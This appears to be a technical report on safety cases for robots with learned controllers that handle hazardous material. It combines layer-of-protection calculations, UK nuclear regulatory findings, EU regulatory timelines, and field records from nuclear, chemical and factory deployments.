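Before a site lets the arm carry toxic powder, it needs to estimate how often powder would escape with every safeguard in place. Chemical plants make such estimates with layer-of-protection analysis, which takes one accident scenario at a time:

1. Engineers estimate how often the error that starts the accident occurs.
2. They list the safeguard layers that could stop it and estimate each layer's probability of failure on demand.
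3. They multiply the frequency by all of these probabilities.
4. They compare the result with the frequency that the site is willing to accept, and add another layer if it is too high.

Suppose the learned controller makes 10 dangerous errors a year, each of which would spill the powder if nothing stopped it. The safety filter misses 1 in 100 of them, and the supervisor misses 1 in 10 of those that get past the filter:

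$$10 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.01 \text{ releases a year}$$

This is one release a century, where a release means that powder leaves its container. The powder reaches the room only if the glovebox also fails.

The inputs are illustrative, and an error in any of them changes the answer by the same factor. If the controller actually makes 100 dangerous errors a year, the site should expect a release every ten years. The supervisor's figure is especially hard to check. With the original inputs, only one error in ten years gets past the filter, so most supervisors would never face a real one. A site could stage errors in a mock-up, but people probably pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

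### What counts as a layer

A runtime monitor and a supervisor who acts only on its alerts form a single layer of protection, because both must succeed for an error to be caught. If each succeeds 90% of the time, together they miss almost 1 error in 5. It is easy to count them as two layers and multiply their failure rates, which gives 1 in 100. That calculation would be fair if the monitor could stop the arm by itself and the supervisor also watched the arm directly.

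Each layer also stops only some kinds of error, and a safety filter can't stop a mix-up of materials. Suppose that once in five years someone mislabels a container whose contents would give off toxic fumes in the furnace, and that the weight check misses 1 in 10 such mistakes. This gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 releases a year, twice as many as the dangerous movements cause. The site has to add the scenarios together, and in this example it would be wrong to spend the money on a better filter.

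### When one fault disables two layers

The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of the filter's failures happen because a camera has fogged up or moved, and that the supervisor relies on the same camera. In those cases the supervisor can't see the problem either:

$$10 \times 0.01 \times (0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 0.028 \text{ releases a year}$$

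The site should now expect a release every 36 years instead of every 100. In general, if errors occur $F$ times a year, the filter fails with probability $p_1$, the supervisor fails with probability $p_2$, and a share $\beta$ of the filter's failures also disables the supervisor, the frequency of releases is

$$F\,p_1\,\big[\beta + (1-\beta)\,p_2\big]$$

The table shows the releases per year for different values of $\beta$, with the same 10 errors a year and the same filter:

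| Share of filter failures that also blind the supervisor | Supervisor misses 1 in 10 | Supervisor misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 20% | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 0.055 | 0.051 |

Better supervision helps little when the camera is shared. In the 20% row, a supervisor who misses a tenth as many errors lowers the frequency of releases by only about a quarter. Giving the original supervisor a separate view of the container would do more, bringing the frequency back to 0.01. The separate camera shouldn't look through the same window, since fog on the glass would obscure both views.

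Whether the arrangement is acceptable can also depend on the shared fault. If the limit for the site is one release in 1,000 years, then under the first calculation it needs one more layer that fails no more than 1 time in 10. With the shared camera, that layer must fail no more than 1 time in 28.

The layers give even less protection if the filter shares a fault with the learned controller. Suppose one of the 10 errors a year happens because someone has knocked the camera, and the filter uses that camera to measure distances. The filter then misses that error as well as 1 in 100 of the other nine, so 1.09 errors a year get past it instead of 0.1. Even if the supervisor has an independent view, the site should expect a release about every nine years. If the supervisor also relies on the knocked camera, it should expect about one a year. Tests of the filter with the camera in the right place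 would not reveal this problem, because they would still give a failure rate of 1 in 100.

For this reason, a speed cap or furnace interlock that doesn't rely on the cameras is worth more than its failure rate alone suggests.

Learned components can also share faults through their training. Adelard points out that spreading a task over many identical AI systems may achieve little, because one systematic fault can make them all fail. Developers can train each copy on different data or in a different order, but the effect is unpredictable and they must then test every version. Any gap common to all the training data would remain. If no training image shows a glass lid, the controller, the detector that draws no-go zones and the runtime monitor may all miss one.

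Voting between several models also protects less when the models make the same mistakes. If three detectors each overlook 5% of objects and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote would overlook only 0.7%. If they all overlook the same objects, the figure stays at 5%.

### Assuming that the AI will fail

Layer-of-protection analysis starts with an error rate, and UK regulators doubt that anyone can supply one for a learned controller. In their 2023 sandbox, ONR and the Environment Agency worked with industry experts on a mock safety case for a robotic glovebox that processes highly radioactive material. They considered two ways to use AI. In one, a person steers the arms while the AI gives force feedback to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI carries out whole tasks and a person supervises from a distance.

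The group thought a numerical reliability claim for the AI component was not possible at the time. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had failed, and the group felt reliability numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour. It concluded that designers should set the AI's probability of failure to 1 where a failure could have serious consequences.

In the glovebox example, ten trips a day on 250 working days make 2,500 trips a year. If designers assume a dangerous error on every trip, the filter and supervisor together let through 2.5 releases a year, even when they fail independently. To get back to one release a century, the two layers could fail together only once in 250,000 trips. Designers could not justify claiming that for any filter and supervisor. They would need protection that works however often the arm makes a mistake, such as a lid, less powder per trip or containment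 that withstands the arm's full force.

The group also recommended locking the algorithm so that it can change only through a controlled modification. It considered continuously learning systems unlikely to be justifiable for safe operation, except as an aid with no safety role. Even with a locked controller, aging motors or changes in lighting can create conditions it was not trained for. When a site moves the controller to a new phase of work, the group advised assuming that the old training data is inadequate until someone shows otherwise. It also suggested testing at the site instead of the factory, because the surroundings affect how the AI performs.

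The group also recommended deploying AI in phases and building up experience. In one idea from the workshops, the AI would first learn from the operator, then work under supervision, and finally work autonomously within limits that don't rely on AI. The group also proposed watching for unintended effects such as extra dust or waste. This check is slow, but it could reveal small, repeated spills that no camera has detected.

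These findings come from workshops on one hypothetical glovebox, so a site can't treat them as formal rules or as a guarantee that a design following them will pass.

### Credit for better models

If designers always assume that the AI fails, they give no credit for a better model. They would rate a controller that makes 10 dangerous errors a year the same as one that makes 1,000, so a site could buy the worse one without weakening that part of its safety case. Yet with the independent filter and supervisor from the first example, the better controller would cause one release a century, while the worse one would cause one a year.

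There are some good replies to this objection. The sandbox group meant the assumption to last only until engineers can assess the uncertainty in AI. UK operators also have to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, so they would have to explain why they chose the worse controller. And the group thought that many hours of industrial operation might support modest reliability claims for a robot.

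To work out how strong the containment has to be, a site should assume that the arm will do the worst thing it can. But measured error rates, however rough, make more sense for choosing between two controllers or estimating how often the supervisor will have to step in.

### Sorting waste with a camera and a gamma detector

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a later exercise with a more concrete example. Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services, which are responsible for old nuclear sites in Britain, are considering AI for separating intermediate-level radioactive waste from less active low-level waste. People now identify certain items by eye and also use gamma checks. This manual process has sent no items to the wrong waste stream.

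In the new design, an image-recognition model identifies items, and a separate gamma detector, which doesn't use AI, checks the radioactivity of those items. The model's detection performance is currently about 80%. The sites want to sort more items without losing the accuracy of manual sorting.

Whether the gamma detector makes up for the weak model depends on which items the model has to pick out. Suppose it has to pick intermediate-level items out of a stream that otherwise goes to a low-level store. If the 80% figure means that it finds four in five, it misses 200 of every 1,000 intermediate-level items. The detector checks only the items the model picks out, so those 200 go to the low-level store unchecked. The detector catches only the opposite mistake, in which the model picks out a low-level item.

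Now suppose the model picks low-level items out of a stream that otherwise goes to the intermediate-level store. The detector then measures every item the model picks before that item takes the less protective route. Any low-level item the model overlooks goes to a more protective store than it needs, which costs money but harms nobody. The same model and detector give much better protection in this arrangement. ONR does not specify which arrangement the sites plan to use.

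The sites could also pass everything through the detector. If it missed 1 item in 100, only 2 of the 200 overlooked items would get through. That is a large improvement but still worse than the manual record, and the extra measurements might use up much of the time the model saves.

A camera and a gamma detector make a good pair because few faults affect both. Dirt on the lens, for example, doesn't affect the radiation reading. They can still fail together, for instance if a heavy metal object lies on top of a radioactive one, hiding it from the camera and shielding its radiation.

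ONR's other main example, weld inspection, has the same weakness. A model flags X-ray-type images that appear to show serious defects and clears the rest. An expert reviews every flagged image but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is to detect 90% of serious defects, the current industry standard. If 100 welds have serious defects, the model may clear 10 of them, and an expert who samples one cleared image in 20 will probably see at most one of those 10. In both examples, the model's most dangerous mistakes are among the cases it passes, which people or instruments check less than the cases it flags.

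ONR found no fundamental reason these proposals would conflict with existing regulation, but whether they meet the requirements will depend on the detailed design. Like the 2023 findings, this is not a formal regulatory position.

ONR also expects operators to start with strict controls while the AI's reliability is uncertain, and to relax any that experience shows to be unnecessarily burdensome. This is reasonable, but operators can't tell from a clean record which layer prevented releases. If the glovebox site removes its supervisor after several years without a release, expected releases rise from 0.028 to 0.1 a year, even though the robot performs as well as before.

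Logging every time a layer steps in would help. If the filter blocks about 10 dangerous commands a year, the site has a measured value for the hardest input in the calculation. The log leaves out errors the filter missed, so it can't show how reliable the filter is. A sudden rise from 10 to 50 blocked commands a year would still be a good reason to keep the supervisor.

### Justifying the whole system

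Adelard's research for ONR reaches much the same conclusion as the sandboxes. Nobody can yet show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional technology, so a site has to justify the whole system instead. Adelard describes three arguments a site can use to do this, and the site will probably need a mixture of them.

A site can argue that the system tolerates the AI's failures. If the arm carries only sealed containers that survive a drop, many of its errors will release nothing. This argument is the most robust because it doesn't depend on knowing the AI's error rate, but it no longer holds once a container is open.

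A site can also argue that other parts of the system stop an AI failure from causing harm. Layer-of-protection analysis supports this argument, but the analysis is only as good as the evidence that the layers fail independently.

The remaining argument is that the AI removes more risk than it adds. Suppose the robot replaces 2,500 manual transfers a year, and someone has to put their hands in the gloves once a month to rescue it. Each of the 12 rescues a year would have to be about 200 times as dangerous as an ordinary transfer to cancel the benefit. This estimate leaves out spills caused by the robot, and reaching in beside a jammed arm with an open container is clearly more dangerous than routine work. Adelard considers a successful case unlikely if a failure, or the recovery from it, is far more hazardous than the original task.

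Someone still has to decide how much evidence a given robot needs. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades the risk by what a failure would do to safety functions and whether anyone would notice it:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failure | Low | Medium | High |

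One robot can belong in both rows. A conventional monitor can detect the arm swinging towards the window, but if the controller picks up the wrong one of two identical containers, everything may look normal until the furnace heats up. The site should grade the robot by the second kind of failure and try to make it detectable, for example by weighing the container.

The grading leaves out failure frequency because Adelard considers it hard to determine for AI. Adelard also lists, as a research question, how much monitors can reduce risk. Two of the three numbers in the first calculation, the controller's error rate and the filter's 1 in 100, are therefore still unsettled for AI systems in general.

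Adelard recommends starting with AI that has little effect on safety, such as software that predicts when parts will need maintenance. Systems that conventional monitors can keep within safe bounds would come next, followed by those that are harder to monitor but have a safe state. Safety-critical uses would come last, with tight restrictions. A glovebox arm with strong containment and fixed limits might belong to the second group. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the UK nuclear industry was still early in the first phase of its plan, in which researchers identify gaps. It expects the first low-integrity uses to come in the next phase, which it labels "one to five years".

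### Laws and standards as of December 2026

In September 2024, the UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI, including how to manage a system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes their view that AI-specific nuclear standards are unlikely in the near future. In the meantime, they suggest starting from existing nuclear standards and considering how AI differs. The glovebox arm uses a learned controller for its autonomy, so it is easier to reduce the consequences of failure, for instance with a lid or stronger walls, than to reduce the autonomy.

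The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which requires outside assessment of some machine-learning safety components, applies from 20 January 2027. There is no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers. Which layers a manufacturer counts as protection could therefore have legal consequences. If its safety case relies on a learned monitor to stop the arm, that monitor performs a safety function and may need outside assessment. A learned controller surrounded by conventional safeguards is less likely to need it.

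The EU AI Act would have added a second set of duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An amending law removed machinery from the direct scope of these duties and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Eurogip, a French occupational safety organisation, says the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should then need only one conformity assessment for a machine and its AI safety component.

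| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment to the AI Act comes into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties start for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties start for AI in products still within direct scope, and the Commission's deadline for machinery expires |

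Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the last two starting dates for the AI Act, both of which are later than the original general date of August 2026.

The exemption for machinery was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to the law firm Freshfields. Its supporters argued that two sets of rules would cause duplication and hinder innovation. AI in medical devices and toys stays within the AI Act's direct scope. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the change leaves safeguards for workers uncertain. Manufacturers can follow the Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

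A single assessment of the whole robot fits the evidence better than a separate one for its AI, since safety depends on how the parts work together. But a manufacturer that sells a glovebox robot in February 2027 may have to wait almost 18 months to learn the AI-specific requirements. If it designs the robot without detailed logs or a way to replace the model, adding them later could be expensive.

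International standards don't yet fill the gap. The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI systems offers guidance but sets no requirements. It describes ways to test AI systems and control their failures, covers the use of AI to develop safety functions, and is intended to be consistent with IEC 61508.

Two related documents are of limited help with a glovebox. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should manage its AI, including assessing risks and reviewing performance, but following it doesn't establish a controller's failure rate. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Adelard finds its principles useful, although a car can often pull over and stop, while stopping the arm may not be safe.

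Adelard concludes that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing these systems. ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will probably need its own framework of evidence, in proportion to the AI's role and how much it could add to the risk.

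## Trials and deployments at working sites

Records from robots with learned controllers already working near hazardous materials would be the most useful evidence for a safety case, but they are scarce. In most published trials at nuclear and chemical sites, a person steers the robot or the robot follows a programmed plan, so the results are better evidence about containment, radio links and operators than about learned control.

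### Sellafield's arm in two active gloveboxes

The arm in Sellafield's RrOBO project worked by remote control. In 2023, operators used an arm in a containment sleeve to move equipment, take swabs, clean surfaces and scan for radiation, according to Sellafield Ltd's *Nuclear gloveboxes*. The team first used the system in an active glovebox, one with radioactive contamination inside, in November 2024. By July 2025 the team had used it in two active gloveboxes.

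The main safeguards were the glovebox, months of off-site testing and a person directing the arm. AtkinsRéalis, the engineering company that developed the system, also led the work on the safety case.

The trial is good evidence that a team can put a robotic arm into an old glovebox, do precise work with it and keep the containment intact. However, it covered only two of the site's more than 700 gloveboxes. AtkinsRéalis says the team looked early on for the gloveboxes best suited to robots, so the result may not apply to the more awkward ones.

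The evidence about operators is weaker. According to Sellafield Ltd, engineers operated the robot in the active trial while Sellafield's operators supported them and gave feedback. This shows that specialists can do the work, but not how well the site's own staff would manage on an ordinary shift. The company's announcement also doesn't report hours of operation, faults or near misses.

Remote-controlled work can't show how a learned controller would behave. If the arm catches on a cable, a learned controller might keep pushing when a person who sees the problem can stop. The trial also didn't test whether a monitor would detect such a mistake or whether a supervisor could take over in time. But remote-controlled work could still help engineers prepare for learned control, because they can record the forces that ordinary tasks require and set a force cap just above them.

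### The claim to a first AI-controlled robot

In 2017, a robot arm at the Springfields nuclear site in England cut contaminated metal with a 6-kilowatt laser, according to the University of Birmingham's *Track record and leadership*. In CORDIS's *The robots are coming to clean up our nuclear sites*, Rustam Stolkin, coordinator of the EU-funded nuclear waste-sorting project RoMaNS, called this the first deployment anywhere of an autonomous, AI-controlled robot in a radioactive environment.

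The robot was less independent than "AI-controlled" suggests. University of Birmingham's *ERL* describes how the laser cutting works:

1. The robot moves a camera to several viewpoints and builds a 3D model of the scene.
2. Software separates the object from the background.
3. A person chooses where to cut with two mouse clicks.
4. Software plans a path along the surface that keeps the laser at the right distance and angle.
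5. It then plans joint movements that follow this path without a collision.

The arm's movements therefore came from geometric planning rather than from recorded demonstrations or trial and error. This is sensible for cutting metal of an unfamiliar shape, and engineers can check the planned path before the laser switches on. The work took place in a hot cell, a shielded room for highly radioactive material, so people could stay outside.

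RoMaNS also used machine learning to choose grasps, but for imitation waste at a test facility in Workington. The software showed its best grasp as a virtual gripper over the camera image, and the robot moved only after a person approved it. This is a good example of approving a step, because the person could see what the robot was about to do.

The University of Birmingham says that no other team has repeated the 2017 achievement at any nuclear site. Whether this is true depends on what counts as repeating it. *FANUC Reliability Underpins Autonomous Laser Cutting Cell for Sellafield*, an undated Engineering Update article that promotes the robots' manufacturer, describes a system that cuts up contaminated waste skips. A robot scans each skip, and software compares the scan with a reference skip and adjusts the cuts. This is easier than cutting an arbitrary shape, so the Birmingham result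 may still be unrepeated. *Semi-autonomous robotic cutting*, from the UK's National Centre for Nuclear Robotics, claims only that nobody has repeated autonomous cutting in an active cell. If Birmingham's claim covers any autonomous robot in a radioactive facility, a later inspection robot at JET is a counterexample.

### Inspection robots at nuclear sites

Since 2017, walking robots have become a common choice for nuclear inspection. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes a three-day trial in 2021 of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. In 2023/24, a customised Spot followed inspection routes in a highly radioactive area. In 2025, an operator controlled a Spot from outside the site boundary. Nuclear Engineering International reports a trial of a tool for taking contamination swabs, which is closer to handling hazardous material because the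 robot has to touch contaminated surfaces.

Sellafield Ltd now plans to use these robots routinely. Its account lists milestones but not falls, rescues or lost connections, so it doesn't show how much help the robots needed.

*AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spot robot that inspected the reactor hall at JET, the former fusion experiment, for 35 days in early 2024. Engineers first steered it around the hall to build a map. It then walked scheduled routes by itself, taking pictures and measuring temperature, humidity and gamma radiation. It navigated by matching laser scans to the map, so it was autonomous but did not use a learned controller. If something blocked a route, the software looked for another one, and when the battery ran low it sent the robot back to its charger.

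The robot completed 81 missions, with 19.5 hours of activity in total. People intervened 16 times. Ten interventions were minor, such as changing the map or adding a mission. One was more serious, and five were full restarts of the software or hardware.

The five restarts happened because a program for managing the software sometimes shut everything down when operators reconnected to the system. The same robot had already spent 49 days at a test facility, where this fault probably caused three restarts, but the engineers couldn't identify it then. At JET, people adjusted the schedule more often because of construction and maintenance work, which made the pattern visible.

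In the glovebox, a supervisor who connects to find out why the arm has stopped could crash the software that is holding the container level. Engineers should test what happens when people connect, disconnect and reconnect during a task.

### AI robots planned for Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, shows how long it takes to prepare even a conventional robot. About 880 tonnes of melted fuel and other debris remain. The plant's operator, TEPCO, has removed about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). On 2 October 2026, TEPCO began inserting a new robot arm into the containment vessel of reactor 2. The work should take about half a year and includes using water jets to cut away rails and cables in the arm's path. TEPCO expects to start removing debris with the arm in 2027,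 and will probably remove several grams.

The research body IRID developed an arm that is 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes. IRID's *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026) describes tests of the arm's operation in a mock-up and of its camera under radiation. The arm reached Japan in July 2021 but didn't move to the plant until April 2026. IRID doesn't mention learned control.

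Japan's economy ministry, METI, also wants robots that can act by themselves. METI's *The Decommissioning Research and Development Plan for FY2026* (2026) includes a project on walking robots with "physical AI", meaning AI that recognises its surroundings and acts on them. A robot would enter a reactor building, find its way to high-radiation areas on the first floor, take measurements and return to the entrance. The ministry wants to rely less on skilled remote operators, who are hard to replace, and to reduce the radiation dose to the workers who prepare each operation.

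In the fiscal year that started in April 2026, developers are to build a virtual copy of the site from laser scans and train the AI in it. They plan to build a prototype and test it in mock-ups the following year. The project is a feasibility study, so its results won't come from work inside a damaged reactor building.

A team of six organisations won METI funding for a decommissioning project in June 2026 (PR Times, *Kufusha and 5 Other Organizations Selected for METI Decommissioning Project*, 2026). Its lead company, Kufusha (2026), works with reinforcement learning, imitation learning and vision-language-action models. The mock-up tests will be especially important because *MANIGUARD* found that violation rates in simulation were almost no help in predicting those on a physical arm. A virtual building may also leave out wet floors, loose cables and patches of dust that a laser scan doesn't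 capture well.

The Japanese government and TEPCO intend to set up a consortium before the end of 2026 to use physical AI in decommissioning the Fukushima nuclear plant, Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, citing the newspaper Nikkei. Possible projects include drones, data-collecting robots, and arms that cut and remove pipes. TEPCO doesn't plan to start large-scale debris retrieval from reactor 3 until fiscal 2037, so there is time to start with inspection, where a mistake is less likely to release radioactive material.

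### A valve in a damaged chemical plant

The response to a chemical plant fire in Germany in November 2024 shows why robots that work well in a laboratory may not be deployed in an emergency. After the fire, workers found an explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged reactor. Someone had to open a valve to let in an inert gas, but turning it could have set off an explosion. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team opened the valve using a tracked robot operated from about 200 metres away.

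Operators steered the robot throughout. The team removed a module with depth cameras, thermal cameras and software that could have helped with navigation, because it needed a Wi-Fi link that nobody could set up in time and lacked protection against water and corrosive fumes. This left the operators with only the manufacturer's cameras and controls.

The team practised on a similar valve in another building and found that the robot might tip over if it reached too far. The plant's locksmith shop therefore made an extension for the arm, with a loop of metal rope at the end. The loop could pull the valve lever even if the arm was slightly out of position, which made the task easier without better software. The team also fixed the tool firmly to the gripper, because dropping it on the reactor could have caused an explosion.

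The robot reached the valve in about 10 minutes and opened it. A drone meant to provide a second view inside aborted its flight because the radio signal was too weak. Another drone, outside, filmed a flow meter, which confirmed that the gas was moving. This was a good check because a picture of the lever could have shown only that it had turned. Corrosion damaged the robot's seals and tracks, which the team later had to replace.

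One successful mission can't establish a failure rate, but it shows some of the problems a learned controller would face. Lichtenfeld and colleagues point out that burned and deformed objects are rare in training data, so object detectors would probably perform worse at such a site. The operators had help from a member of the plant's crisis team, who identified the right reactor and valve in the camera images.

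The oil and gas industry uses walking robots mainly for inspection, and *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) cites their deployment at offshore facilities. Using robots to handle equipment is at an earlier stage. *SPIRIT* (2026) combines learned perception with shared control to move an inspection robot between pipes and turn a valve, but it does so in a demonstration set-up rather than a working refinery.

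### Learned control on a motor production line

The most detailed record of learned control in regular production comes from an electric motor factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that picked up motors, inserted three cables into each and soldered them in place. Skilled workers had done this by hand because the cables bend and the holes leave less than a millimetre of clearance.

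Kim and colleagues used learning only for the variable parts of the job. One learned controller lined up the gripper with a motor, and others inserted the cables and guided the soldering iron. Each needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data. A conventional program set the order of the steps, and the robot used fixed movements wherever the geometry stayed the same. When a force sensor under the motor detected a stuck cable, which the cameras often couldn't show, the robot pulled back a few millimetres and tried again.

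With this division, the learned controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time in separate tests with 150 attempts per task. A version of π0.5 trained on the same small amount of data did worse at inserting cables than conventional software. Kim and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the physical robot, but found safe exploration difficult, partly because the tip of the soldering iron was easy to damage.

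On the production line, the robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, excluding stoppages. It succeeded in 322 of 324 cable operations, or 99.4%. Operators repaired the two failures by hand in about 47 seconds each. The line also stopped three times, once because solder jammed in the feeder and twice because an operator had forgotten to load cables.

Both operations failed in the same way. The cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent and then suddenly snapped in. As it vibrated, it briefly looked fully inserted, so the software ended the step. The cable then slipped partly out. Kim and colleagues later changed the software so that the cable has to appear inserted for half a second before the step ends.

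The same thing could happen with the furnace rule if a container rocks as the arm sets it down, briefly closing the switch on the stand. Requiring a steady signal for about a second would prevent this with almost no downside.

The robot worked without a fence. A laser scanner measured the space around it, and a neural network estimated which parts contained something the robot could hit. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed if anything entered an outer zone and stopped if anything entered the inner zone. In a replay of recordings from ten motors, these slowdowns and stops added about 9% to the production time, compared with 23% for a simple rule that stopped the robot whenever the scanner detected something within 20 centimetres of the table.

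The system saves time, but as in Bricher and Müller's trial, safety depends on a neural network detecting the worker. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype without safety certification, and five hours is far too short to measure how often it misses people. Even at the reduced speed, the impact energy they calculated was 2.7 times the limit for a face. They considered contact with the face unlikely because the robot works below head height, although a worker might bend down to load parts. Slowing the robot to 43% would have met the limit.

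All the authors work for Neuromeka, which makes the robot and owns the factory. They had spent about a year developing the system, so other companies shouldn't expect the same results after a quick installation.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in a motor factory than in a glovebox. A badly inserted cable stays where it is until someone fixes it, and stopping the robot is nearly always safe. The operator found both failures during routine inspections, which took place every 12 to 15 minutes. In a glovebox, spilled powder could spread in that time. If the glovebox robot failed at the same rate, 2 in 324, it would fail about 15 times a year over 2,500 trips. Many of those failures might be harmless, such as a missed grip on a closed container, but the factory record is not enough to estimate how many would spill powder.

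### Comparing the records

| Case | Learned part | What directed the robot | Main safeguards | Length of run | Interventions and problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RrOBO gloveboxes, 2024–25 | None | Engineers, by remote control | Glovebox containment, off-site tests | Not given | Containment held; no count of faults |
| Springfields laser cutting, 2017 | None in the arm's movements | Planning software, after a person chose the cut | Shielded cell, human choice of cut | Not given | Not given |
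| JET inspection, 2024 | None in the navigation | Map and schedule | Rerouting, automatic return to charger | 35 days, with 19.5 hours of missions | 10 minor interventions, 1 serious one and 5 full restarts |
| Fukushima reactor 2 arm, 2026 | None described | Remote operation | Years of tests, including in a mock-up | About half a year planned | Work still under way |
| German chemical plant, 2024 | None | Operators, by remote control | Distance, rehearsal, flexible tool | About 10 minutes to reach the valve | One aborted drone flight, corrosion damage |
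| Motor factory, 2026 study | Gripping, insertion, soldering and obstacle detection | Learned controllers within a programmed sequence | Force sensor, uncertified neural monitor, inspection | 5 hours 10 minutes | 2 manual repairs, 3 stoppages |

No case in the table combined learned control of the robot's movements with hazardous material. Only the motor factory used learned control, and the hazards were at the nuclear and chemical sites. It is reasonable to use evidence from both kinds of site when designing a trial, but that evidence can't replace the trial itself.

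The intervention figures also need careful reading because researchers count differently. Staniaszek and colleagues report an average of 140 hours between interventions at JET, excluding minor ones. They divided all 35 days, including nights on the charger, by six interventions. The average is just over three hours if only the robot's time on missions is counted.

A percentage of autonomous operation can be even harder to interpret. *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026) reports autonomy rates above 90% for a walking robot in three missions on Mount Etna. One mission needed no interventions and another needed four, and some of the interventions protected the equipment. The rate depends on how long interventions last and how far apart they are, so a person who saves a robot from a fall in five seconds hardly lowers it. If the robot were carrying a container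 of toxic powder, that intervention could be the most important event in the record.

The count can also leave out routine help. In the motor factory, an operator came to load parts or remove motors every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 21 to 26 times during the run. Kim and colleagues reasonably treat these visits as normal work. In a glovebox, each visit could mean putting hands back into the gloves, so a site should count every visit and report the number per open-container transfer.

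## Accident records and what they can prove

Trials that last a few hours or weeks are too short to show how often rare accidents happen. Official accident records cover far more work, but they provide almost no evidence about learned control, because nobody routinely records which robots use it. They are more useful for understanding how people get hurt around robots.

### The 2018 Amazon release

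On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent ruptured in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, releasing concentrated capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli peppers hot. Twenty-four workers went to hospital and about 30 others were treated at the warehouse, mostly for difficulty breathing or a burning throat or eyes, according to *U.S. reviewing robot accident that injured Amazon workers* (Associated Press, 2018). One woman was in critical condition at first, but officials expected her to leave hospital the next day.

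Most reports blamed an automated machine for puncturing the can. Asbury Park Press' *Bear spray incident at NJ Amazon warehouse shines light on safety record* (2018) instead reported that the can fell off a shelf. Both accounts could be true if a machine hit the can after it fell. A similar accident had happened in 2015, when a robot at an Amazon warehouse in Texas ran over a can of bear repellent, according to public records cited in Wired's *Amazon Has a History of Bear Repellent Accidents* (2018).

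The reports don't establish whether the New Jersey machine used a learned controller. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists the physical system and its level of autonomy as unknown. A machine running a fixed program could have crushed the can just as easily, so the accident is not evidence for or against learned control.

The safety regulator OSHA opened an inquiry that it expected to take up to six months, but it does not seem to have published the outcome. FastDOL's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES INC*, a page that compiles federal enforcement records, lists a follow-up inspection at the site in February 2019 with no violations. That inspection could have been part of this inquiry or of a separate one that year into medical care at the warehouse. Type Investigations' *Off the Books* (2019) describes a warning letter from the medical care inquiry about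 six injured workers who had received inadequate care. FastDOL's *AMAZON FULFILLMENT SERVICES* lists three violations at the warehouse but doesn't date them.

### Which layers could have prevented the harm

Some safeguards would have helped whichever account is right, while others depend on what the machine did. The table compares the two possibilities.

| Layer | If a machine punctured the can while handling it | If the can fell and a machine ran over it |
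|---|---|---|
| Rule on what the machine may handle | Prevents the release if it keeps such cans out of automated areas | Prevents the release in the same way |
| Force limit | Could help if the limit is below the force that punctures a can | Little help, because the machine's weight may be enough |
| Runtime monitor | Could help if it detects a bad grip in time | Could help if it detects a small object on the floor |
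| Supervisor | Probably too late to stop the puncture, but can start an evacuation | The same, unless someone sees the can fall |
| Containment | A closed store with its own extraction would keep most of the spray away from workers | No help if the can falls outside the store |

The rule would probably have been the best safeguard, since it needs no sensor and no quick reaction. Tougher packaging could also have helped. An Amazon worker in Indiana, where a dropped can had ruptured earlier in 2018, told Wired that the plastic package popped open when people picked it up.

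The building gave only partial protection. It had ventilation, and the spray affected only part of the third floor, according to NPR's *Robot Punctures Can Of Bear Repellent At Amazon Warehouse, Sickening Workers*. But 54 of the people working there needed treatment. The area reopened at 5 p.m. the same day, as Nieto-Munoz (2018) reported in *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical*. A room contaminated with plutonium powder could stay closed for much longer.

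### Injuries and deaths in official records

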